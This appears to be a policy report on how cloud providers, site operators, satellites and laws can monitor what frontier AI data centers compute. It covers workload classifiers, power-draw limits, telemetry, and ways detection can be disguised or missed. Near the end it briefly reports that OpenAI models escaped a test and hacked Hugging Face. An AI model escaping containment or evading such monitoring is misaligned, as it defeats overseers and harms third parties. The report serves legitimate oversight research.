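The site operator measures cooling and how much power each building, and usually each group of racks, draws. It can watch the load rise and fall, but it has no direct way to tell which job is running. It normally also runs the locks, cameras and guards, so it knows who enters and what equipment arrives.

A cloud company that owns chips and also maintains the machines can read counters built into each chip, such as those for temperature, power draw, clock speed and memory in use. A company that only holds title to the chips gets none of this data automatically. AI XPV Platform, the vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, probably just holds title, so it would not see this data unless its lease requires Anthropic to send reports.

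The cluster operator sees the most. Its scheduler records which account started each job, how many chips the job used and when it ended. Its network switches can log which machines exchanged data, when and how much. Its administrators may also be able to open files on the servers, unless encryption or access controls stop them.

Code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) normally stay with the lab. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically can't keep or inspect them, by design. Microsoft is probably an exception, because it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and so presumably holds a copy of the weights in some form.

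Even without the code, a supplier can learn something of commercial value. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and that this "could inform their competitive strategies", Forlini reported. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has used the information this way, but it would make little sense if suppliers saw nothing useful. The suppliers might learn as much from the size and timing of Anthropic's orders as from telemetry.

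### What narrows the view

Under a bare-metal contract, the provider normally loses the scheduler's records and any counters it would have read through its own software. According to Heim and colleagues, it can still measure power consumption and traffic between machines without access to the servers. The provider also knows how many servers it has rented out and for how long, and it usually meters the data that enters and leaves the cluster.

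How much the provider can see depends heavily on who runs the network. If the lab administers the switches as well as the servers, the provider may see little except power, cooling and its own invoices.

Encryption hides the content of stored files and of messages between machines, but not the fact that two machines exchanged a message, when they did so, or roughly how large it was. With ordinary encryption, the processor also has to decrypt data to work on it, so somebody with full control of a server could in principle copy the decrypted data from its memory.

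Confidential computing can hide much of a customer's work from the provider. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's administrator can't read. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. The provider can still measure the power draw and can usually see the pattern of network traffic.

The same hardware can issue a signed statement about the software inside the protected area. A lab could use this to prove that it had run a certain safety test on a model, without handing the model over. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* as a way to verify details of a job while keeping the customer's code and data private. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in production.

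Contracts restrict providers that could technically look at customer data. Cloud companies generally promise not to do so without permission, except to maintain the cluster or comply with the law, and they typically audit their employees' access. A promise is weaker protection than encryption, but it is easier to set aside for a good reason, such as the customer's consent or a court order. Encrypted data stays unreadable until someone with the key unlocks it.

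### Telling training from inference

A model answers a question with a forward pass, which computes an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then applies the changes. When many chips share a training job, they must also exchange results at every step. Researchers have looked for signs of these differences in chip counters, electric current, network traffic and the power draw of whole buildings.

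Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters on Nvidia chips once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to recognize training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. It also performed well on chip models left out of its examples.

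The largest machines in that study had eight chips, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to a job on 100,000. The method also depends on trustworthy counter readings. A cloud company that controls the servers' underlying software can take them itself. If the lab administers the servers, the readings pass through the lab's software, and an outsider could rely on them only with tamper-resistant hardware and signed data. A provider therefore loses one of the most informative sources when a lab moves from an ordinary cloud to servers the lab runs itself, even if the chips are the same.

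An observer can identify the kind of work a chip is doing without relying on the lab's software by measuring the current into the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognize, because the chip mostly waits for memory during it, which briefly lowers its power draw.

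This approach needs physical access to the server, which a landlord may not have. An inspector would probably also need to monitor the site continuously and protect the probes from tampering. One H200 is also far smaller than a frontier cluster.

The strongest evidence from a working data center comes from network traffic. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that Huawei's cloud division has used since October 2024. Huawei rents clusters to customers who don't disclose how they configure their jobs, so its engineers had trouble finding out why some jobs ran slowly. They solved this with records that the network switches already produced: the source, destination, size and timing of each data transfer. The system works in three steps:

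1. It groups chips that exchange data, since chips in one training job communicate only with each other. It then merges groups that use exactly the same machines.
2. It looks at the size of the transfers to see how the customer has divided the model. Chips that each hold a different part of the model send each other transfers of equal size. Chips that hold copies of it exchange larger amounts, in pieces of varying size, at the end of each training step.
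3. It uses the gaps between transfers to find where each step begins and ends.

The system needed one minute of traffic to identify the training jobs and how the customers had divided them, with 100 percent accuracy. Its reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3 percent. However, Huawei tested it on a platform built for training, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would separate training from inference at a site that does both. Still, a provider can use the system to learn the outline of a job without opening any files.

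A site operator that sees only electricity use has less information. Patel and colleagues found in 2023 that training and inference had different power patterns in Microsoft's Azure data centers, according to Rahman and Tajdari. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that chips in a large training job compute together and then communicate together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The timing of this cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, and the paper's detection program tracks the drift.

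In simulations, the program recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A meter that records only total use every few minutes is enough for billing but would be useless for this.

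Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, and they built the model of inference themselves. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could produce a similar rhythm. Batteries, which companies install to protect the grid, can also flatten the signal. Colossus 2 has large batteries, so a meter between them and the grid might miss a rhythm that would be obvious in measurements taken at the servers.

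Another approach is to check whether the chips are doing what the lab said they would do. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU over 23.4 hours as it ran a small language model. A program trained only on declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

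An alarm shows that work is undeclared, but not that it is training. The program was also in alarm almost the whole time the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples, the program flagged all of it. With a short reference recording from a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A lab that starts new experiments every day would struggle to keep its list of declared work complete.

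### False alarms and the limits of the categories

False alarms become a serious problem at the scale of these sites. If a site had 100,000 chips serving users and a classifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of them as training, that would be about 3,000 chips. If each chip triggered one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would have more than 11,000 an hour. A single meter on a whole building, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, would produce about three false alarms a day.

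Heim and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal. The research they relied on included a classifier that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing center at MIT. They warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

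The problem is smaller when an operator combines evidence. A training job occupies thousands of chips for days, so one odd reading matters little. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from successive windows, their simulated meter raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of inference and still caught most training runs. An operator can also ask the customer for an explanation before telling anyone else. Someone who disguises the work can make these methods less accurate, but doing so usually makes the computing less efficient.

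The categories of training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that workload classification depends on the two having distinct signatures, and that the difference may shrink. Labs increasingly improve a model's answers by giving it more computation when it is used. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the graded results, so one job contains a lot of both inference and training.

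A classifier result of "training" is also unsurprising at a site that a frontier lab uses, because the lab trains models there all the time with its management's approval. The classifier can't distinguish an approved run from one that a few employees started for their own purposes, or an ordinary customer's request from an executive's private use of an unreleased model.

### Estimating the size of a run

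A provider can estimate the most computation a customer could have done from its billing records alone:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of use × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent in one example. At that rate, the full Abilene site, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 40 hours. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used that many operations or more.

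Oracle could do this calculation without seeing inside the servers. But it couldn't tell from the total whether OpenAI had run one large job, a thousand small ones or no training at all. Records of network traffic would help, because they show how many chips belong to a job and how long each step takes. A provider that knew the chip model could then make a reasonable estimate for a single run.

Each provider would still see only its own part of a lab's work. Anthropic has so many suppliers that none can calculate the company's total from its own records.

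Power draw is a much weaker guide to the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only the total power drawn. The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data, where the data is stored in memory and the chip's voltage. A chip doing a few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore draw as much power as one doing many that each use little.

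They measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computation a power record can't rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's maximum computation in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format. The 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, but the true figure for power records alone is at least 0.41.

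Extra information narrows the range considerably. With all the additional restrictions considered, including a right for the inspector to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent of capacity. But re-running the work requires the lab's code and data, or a secure way to run them without seeing them, and a landlord with only a power meter has neither.

### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

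In 2023, researchers proposed using this information for oversight. Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training, as a "training transcript" that an inspector could later check. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of anyone seeking very large amounts of compute, under know-your-customer rules modeled on those for banks.

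Heim and colleagues then grouped such measures into four roles for compute providers. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by limiting or withdrawing access. Typically, a customer would declare what it planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with its telemetry, ask about any mismatch and refer serious cases to a regulator.

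They judged some of these tasks much easier than others. Providers already keep suitable records and can shut off an account. They thought providers could probably recognize large-scale training and inference, but could not stop one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

Know-your-customer rules would add little at the labs' largest sites. At Abilene, for example, Oracle already knows that its customer is OpenAI, but it may not know which OpenAI employee started a job. Only the cluster operator's records of individual accounts would show that, and under a bare-metal contract those records belong to the lab.

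Customers could object that a provider should not study their work, and Heim and colleagues agreed that direct access to customers' code and data would be unacceptable. They wanted providers to rely mainly on technical data that many of them already collect, concentrate on the few customers large enough to train frontier models, and use spot checks where the risk is low.

These limits don't fully answer the competitive objection. If Amazon, Google or SpaceX analyzed Anthropic's telemetry more closely for safety reasons, it would also learn more about a rival. Companies without competing models, such as SB Energy and TeraWulf, don't have this conflict of interest, but they see much less. Oracle may be the best placed of the current providers to do this analysis, since it is close to the hardware and has no leading model.

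The US government adopted part of the record-keeping idea in the 2023 order and dropped it when it rescinded the order in January 2025. Much of the research since then has looked for sources of evidence that don't depend on the provider or the lab, such as external current probes, power meters and tamper-resistant features in chips. Huawei's system suggests that a provider could do the technical part at scale today. But Huawei built it to fix slow jobs, and there is little public sign that any provider classifies a frontier lab's work for safety purposes.

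Heim and colleagues also foresaw that some labs would supply their own compute, and argued that a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its use as internal. At Colossus 2, SpaceX would therefore have to keep records of its own training of Grok. Those records could help an auditor later, but SpaceX would be checking itself.

### Five arrangements compared

The companies have not published the telemetry terms for these sites. An asterisk in the table marks an inference from each company's apparent roles and normal industry practice.

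Nvidia may see more of the work at PORTS-Pike than the landlord does, because Nvidia will supply infrastructure software and help with testing. A contractor that repairs servers at Anthropic Direct sites would learn about hardware faults. Colossus 2 needs two rows because SpaceX is an outside party to Anthropic's work there but not to its own. The local utility's meter would record only part of the electricity the site uses, because SpaceX also has its own turbines.

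| Site | Independent party | Power and cooling | Chip health and network traffic | Jobs and user accounts | Code, data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-style cloud | Microsoft | Yes | Network yes, chips often | Chips rented and hours used; individual jobs if Microsoft runs the scheduler* | Normally no, unless Microsoft sells the models itself* |
| Abilene | Oracle, and a site operator that is probably Crusoe | Yes* | Oracle probably yes, site operator no* | Unclear; yes if Oracle administers the servers* | Normally no* |
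| PORTS-Pike | SB Energy | Yes* | Probably no* | No* | No* |
| Anthropic Direct | Fluidstack, Theseus or another contractor | Yes* | Perhaps hardware faults* | Probably no* | No* |
| Colossus 2, Grok's work | Only outside suppliers of power and fuel | Only what they deliver* | No* | No* | No* |
| Colossus 2, Anthropic's rented part | SpaceX | Yes* | Probably yes* | Unclear; yes if SpaceX runs the scheduler* | Normally no* |

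## What can be learned from outside a site

Researchers, journalists and neighbors can work out a lot about a large site without a contract with the lab or access to its meters. A building that uses hundreds of megawatts needs cooling equipment, generators and a substation, most of which stand outdoors. It also needs permits, which US local governments often publish.

Even so, outsiders miss many sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most sites in the database are in the United States. Sites under 100 megawatts attract less attention, but together they could hold significant computing capacity.

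### Measuring a building from above

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images detailed enough to show when a company clears land or puts a roof on a building. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. These images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organization.

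Cooling equipment is especially useful to count because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how the size and number of fans relate to cooling capacity. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

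The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of water through the towers, and that flow converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

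Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The method also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside.

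Public records fill some of the gaps. An application for an air permit normally lists the backup generators and their capacity, and may include blueprints. State building filings give expected completion dates. Utilities sometimes publish how much power a customer has requested. In May 2025, for example, the Memphis utility said that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 megawatts and that xAI had requested 150 more. These documents often describe plans, which can change.

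At Abilene, for example, Epoch AI combined several such clues. A September 2025 image showed many neatly parked cars beside the first building and construction trucks beside the second. The cars suggested that people had started working in the first building, and the site's developer announced the same month that the first phase was live. A state filing gave a December completion date for the second building, which looked finished in a January image. Estimates of total facility power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

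Images can also show whether a company's announcements are accurate. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

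The chips are harder to measure than the power supply because nobody can see them from above. Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, so if it misidentifies the owner, it may also get the chips wrong.

### From gigawatts to chips: OpenAI's fleet

Outsiders can also start from a company's own figures. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into H100-equivalents in four steps:

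1. **Rounding.** OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower.
2. **The meaning of "power".** Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10 percent chance that it meant total facility power. In the second case, it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for some error in OpenAI's figure itself. The middle estimate after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
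3. **The mix of chips.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales, and weights the mix by power. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, for example, 60 percent of the new power would go to the first.
4. **Conversion.** An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

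Epoch AI ran the calculation with many different values for the uncertain inputs. The middle result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The middle result is about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which makes sense for a mix of older and newer chips.

A second estimate starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If that spending grew steadily, it would have reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At roughly $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that is enough to rent 1.64 million of them. This is the middle estimate from Epoch AI's spending model, with a 90 percent interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

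The agreement matters because a mistake about the meaning of "power" or about rental prices would affect only one of the two estimates. The spending estimate also helps to show what OpenAI meant by "power". If the 1.9 gigawatts had been total facility power, the fleet would have been just over 1 million H100-equivalents, near or below the bottom of the range estimated from spending.

Both estimates could still be wrong in the same direction. They rely on OpenAI's disclosed power and reported spending, and it is unclear whether the power figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Both also measure the capacity available to OpenAI, some of which may sit idle. The methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending model gave 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power model gave 384,000, though their ranges overlap. The close match a year later may therefore be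 partly luck.

### The Southaven turbines

The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 offer a practical test of outside monitoring. xAI had already faced a smaller dispute at Colossus 1. In spring 2025, photographs taken from an airplane for an environmental law group showed 35 turbines there, while FAS says xAI had permission for 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

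Colossus 2 depended on turbines even more. In May 2026 it had no power from a utility and ran entirely on the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which tracks the power supply of both sites, gives most of these counts:

| Date | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | xAI's first temporary turbines at Southaven |
| April 2026 | 33 | What civil groups believed when they sued |
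| Soon after the lawsuit | 46 | Count confirmed by the state regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | Temporary turbines that SpaceX agreed to remove |

The groups' figure was too low, but the later increases aren't all corrections, because xAI was also adding turbines quickly. According to Cleanview, 19 of them arrived between March and May. Its satellite count was close to the official counts. *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing In Fight To Keep Gas* (IBTimes UK) reports that court filings showed 57 turbines by mid-May, and *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 59, based on the regulator's emails.

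The turbines also help check the size of the computing cluster. Cleanview estimated that the 59 turbines could generate about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing by Epoch AI's usual PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 megawatts of IT power, close to the 946 megawatts Epoch AI estimated for June. The actual IT power would be lower if xAI kept some turbines in reserve.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14, 2026. The US Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or operate a major source of pollution, and lets private citizens sue to enforce the law. The complaint covers 27 turbines that xAI installed between August and December 2025. According to the NAACP, they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, require pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day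 for each violation.

Much of the case depends on whether the turbines are "mobile". Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP disagreed in its May request for an injunction, arguing that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

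xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. It also argued that it had relied on the regulator's advice, that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that such citizen lawsuits are unconstitutional. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported, and told the court that the case threatened national security.

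The NAACP has won the main rulings so far. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that on October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case. Four days later, the department asked her to declare that the lawsuit could not continue over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*). On October 30, she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

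Judge Brown has not made a final ruling on whether xAI broke the law. Earthjustice, one of the law groups representing the NAACP, lists no injunction on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

SpaceX has started to remove the turbines anyway. In July it agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary ones, which it said would take a year (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). By August 31 it had shut off 11 (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*).

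Gas power will continue at Southaven, because in March the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. The eight turbines described in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines to power Mississippi data* are probably the first of these. An environmental law group has appealed the permit.

Outsiders therefore established the size of the power plant fairly well, but xAI still expanded it from 46 turbines to 69 after the lawsuit began. Counting turbines couldn't settle whether they needed permits, which was a question for the court. It also couldn't show whether they were running, but Earthjustice says thermal drone footage showed turbines operating nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had ruled that such turbines need permits.

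The lawsuit also produced information about Grok's use that no satellite image could have revealed. In October, xAI told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). But xAI volunteered the statement to help the case for keeping the turbines running, and did not name the conflict.

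### What filings to investors added

Outsiders could check their estimates for Colossus 2 against a securities filing. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. In its later share-sale filing, SpaceX described the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which is close to the chiller estimate. Epoch AI used the chip count to work out that SpaceX meant the power of the servers alone. It then added the usual 14 percent for other computing equipment to get 239 megawatts of IT power.

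In the filing, Cleanview also found two deals that were not visible from above. On April 30, 2026, about two weeks after the NAACP sued, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Earlier in the year, it had signed contracts for another $925 million of turbines. The deals suggest that SpaceX expected to rely on its own gas power for years, even though it had described the turbines as temporary.

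Epoch AI also used SpaceX's accounts to estimate how much capacity xAI rented from other companies, none of which would have appeared in images of Memphis. The estimate is a rough 30,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because the accounts combine cloud costs with other infrastructure costs.

Suppliers' filings can also help. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Nvidia almost certainly meant OpenAI.

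SpaceX's disclosure that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 is unusually specific. But in the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX mentioned it only as an example of how it uses its computing capacity and did not say how many chips the run used.

### What outsiders can't see

Outside observers can usually determine a large site's size, construction dates and power source, and often the likely type of chip, but they can learn very little about what the computers are used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user.

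In May 2026, Anthropic took over Colossus 1, one of the world's largest clusters, from another lab. The building, chips and cooling equipment could stay as they were, and the public learned of the change because Anthropic announced it.

Better satellites would help only a little. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. FAS expects these images to show heat from data halls and chillers. They could help confirm that a site is running, but occasional snapshots can't capture the rapid, regular changes in power use during a large training job.

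Outsiders can notice a new data center much more easily than a new use of an existing one. If a few employees started an unapproved training run on chips that were already busy, they would need no new permits, cooling equipment or turbines.

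## What the law requires labs and data center operators to report

Governments can require companies to report what satellites can't show. The US laws on frontier AI require reports from the lab that trains a model, but not from a company that only owns the building, owns the chips or rents them out. They also don't require the lab to disclose where its computing capacity is or how it divides that capacity between jobs. A lab that moves to servers it runs itself therefore has to report the same things, but the move can leave fewer outside companies with records that could confirm its reports.

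The federal government once planned to collect reports on the sites themselves.

### The 2023 plan to register large clusters

President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It called for reports on large training runs and a register of very large computing clusters. Companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" such a cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to the text that Data Center Dynamics quoted.

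Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At an H100's peak speed for 8-bit operations, the threshold converts as follows:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The order didn't specify a number format. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit operations, which would put the threshold at about 101,000 chips. The sites in this table exceed it either way:

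| Site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| One building at Abilene | 127,000 | 2.5 |
| Colossus 1 | At least 220,000, if every chip matches an H100 | More than 4 |
| Project Rainier, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 9 |
| All of Abilene | 1,020,000 | 20 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 22 |

With GB200 chips, a data center needs about 42 megawatts of IT power to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. That is less than half the IT power of one Abilene building, so the same threshold today would also cover many sites unconnected to frontier labs.

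This duty would have fallen on whoever possessed the chips. Oracle would have reported Abilene, SpaceX would have reported Colossus, and a lab that bought its own servers would have had to report them itself. Leased chips are less clear, because a lab that leases and runs them arguably "possesses" the cluster too. Anthropic and the vehicle that owns its Google-designed chips might therefore both have had to report the same machines. The register would have recorded only where the capacity was and who held it, not what anyone used it for.

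In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025. The reporting plan relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial production for national defense. Congress had never passed a statute specifically requiring the reports, so a new president could end the plan without Congress.

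### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

The 2023 order also called for requirements on cloud companies. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. A provider would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal would have revealed very little about the labs covered here. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American, so Microsoft or Oracle would only have had to establish that the customer was not foreign. A lab that ran its own servers would have had no provider to file a report.

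Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule. The rule is legally based partly on an older cybersecurity order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the department might still be able to revive it.

California nearly adopted a broader version. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required operators of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to identify any customer, foreign or American, who bought enough compute to train a very large model. Operators would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed a narrower law, SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 imposes no duties on cluster operators.

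### The laws that apply to labs now

Three laws matter most for the labs' computing and their internal use of models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of SB 53, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended text of the RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
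| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Extra duties by company size | Above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, and the public | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public | The European Commission's AI Office |
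| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Location of compute | No | No | No |
| Allocation of compute | No | No | Only the computation used to train each model |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so a $1 million penalty equals roughly 14 minutes of rent.

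### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 covers models that a lab uses but hasn't released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Its published safety framework must describe how it manages this risk and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties".

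That last phrase covers insiders, but the law's definitions leave out much of what an insider could do. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The risk of an executive personally directing a model through a cyberattack might not count, because a human would be overseeing the model. Under the clause on weights, an employee's theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

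In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho found that the law did not cover the incident. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, wanted the state to toughen it.

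A developer normally has 15 days to tell the state about a reportable incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

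SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

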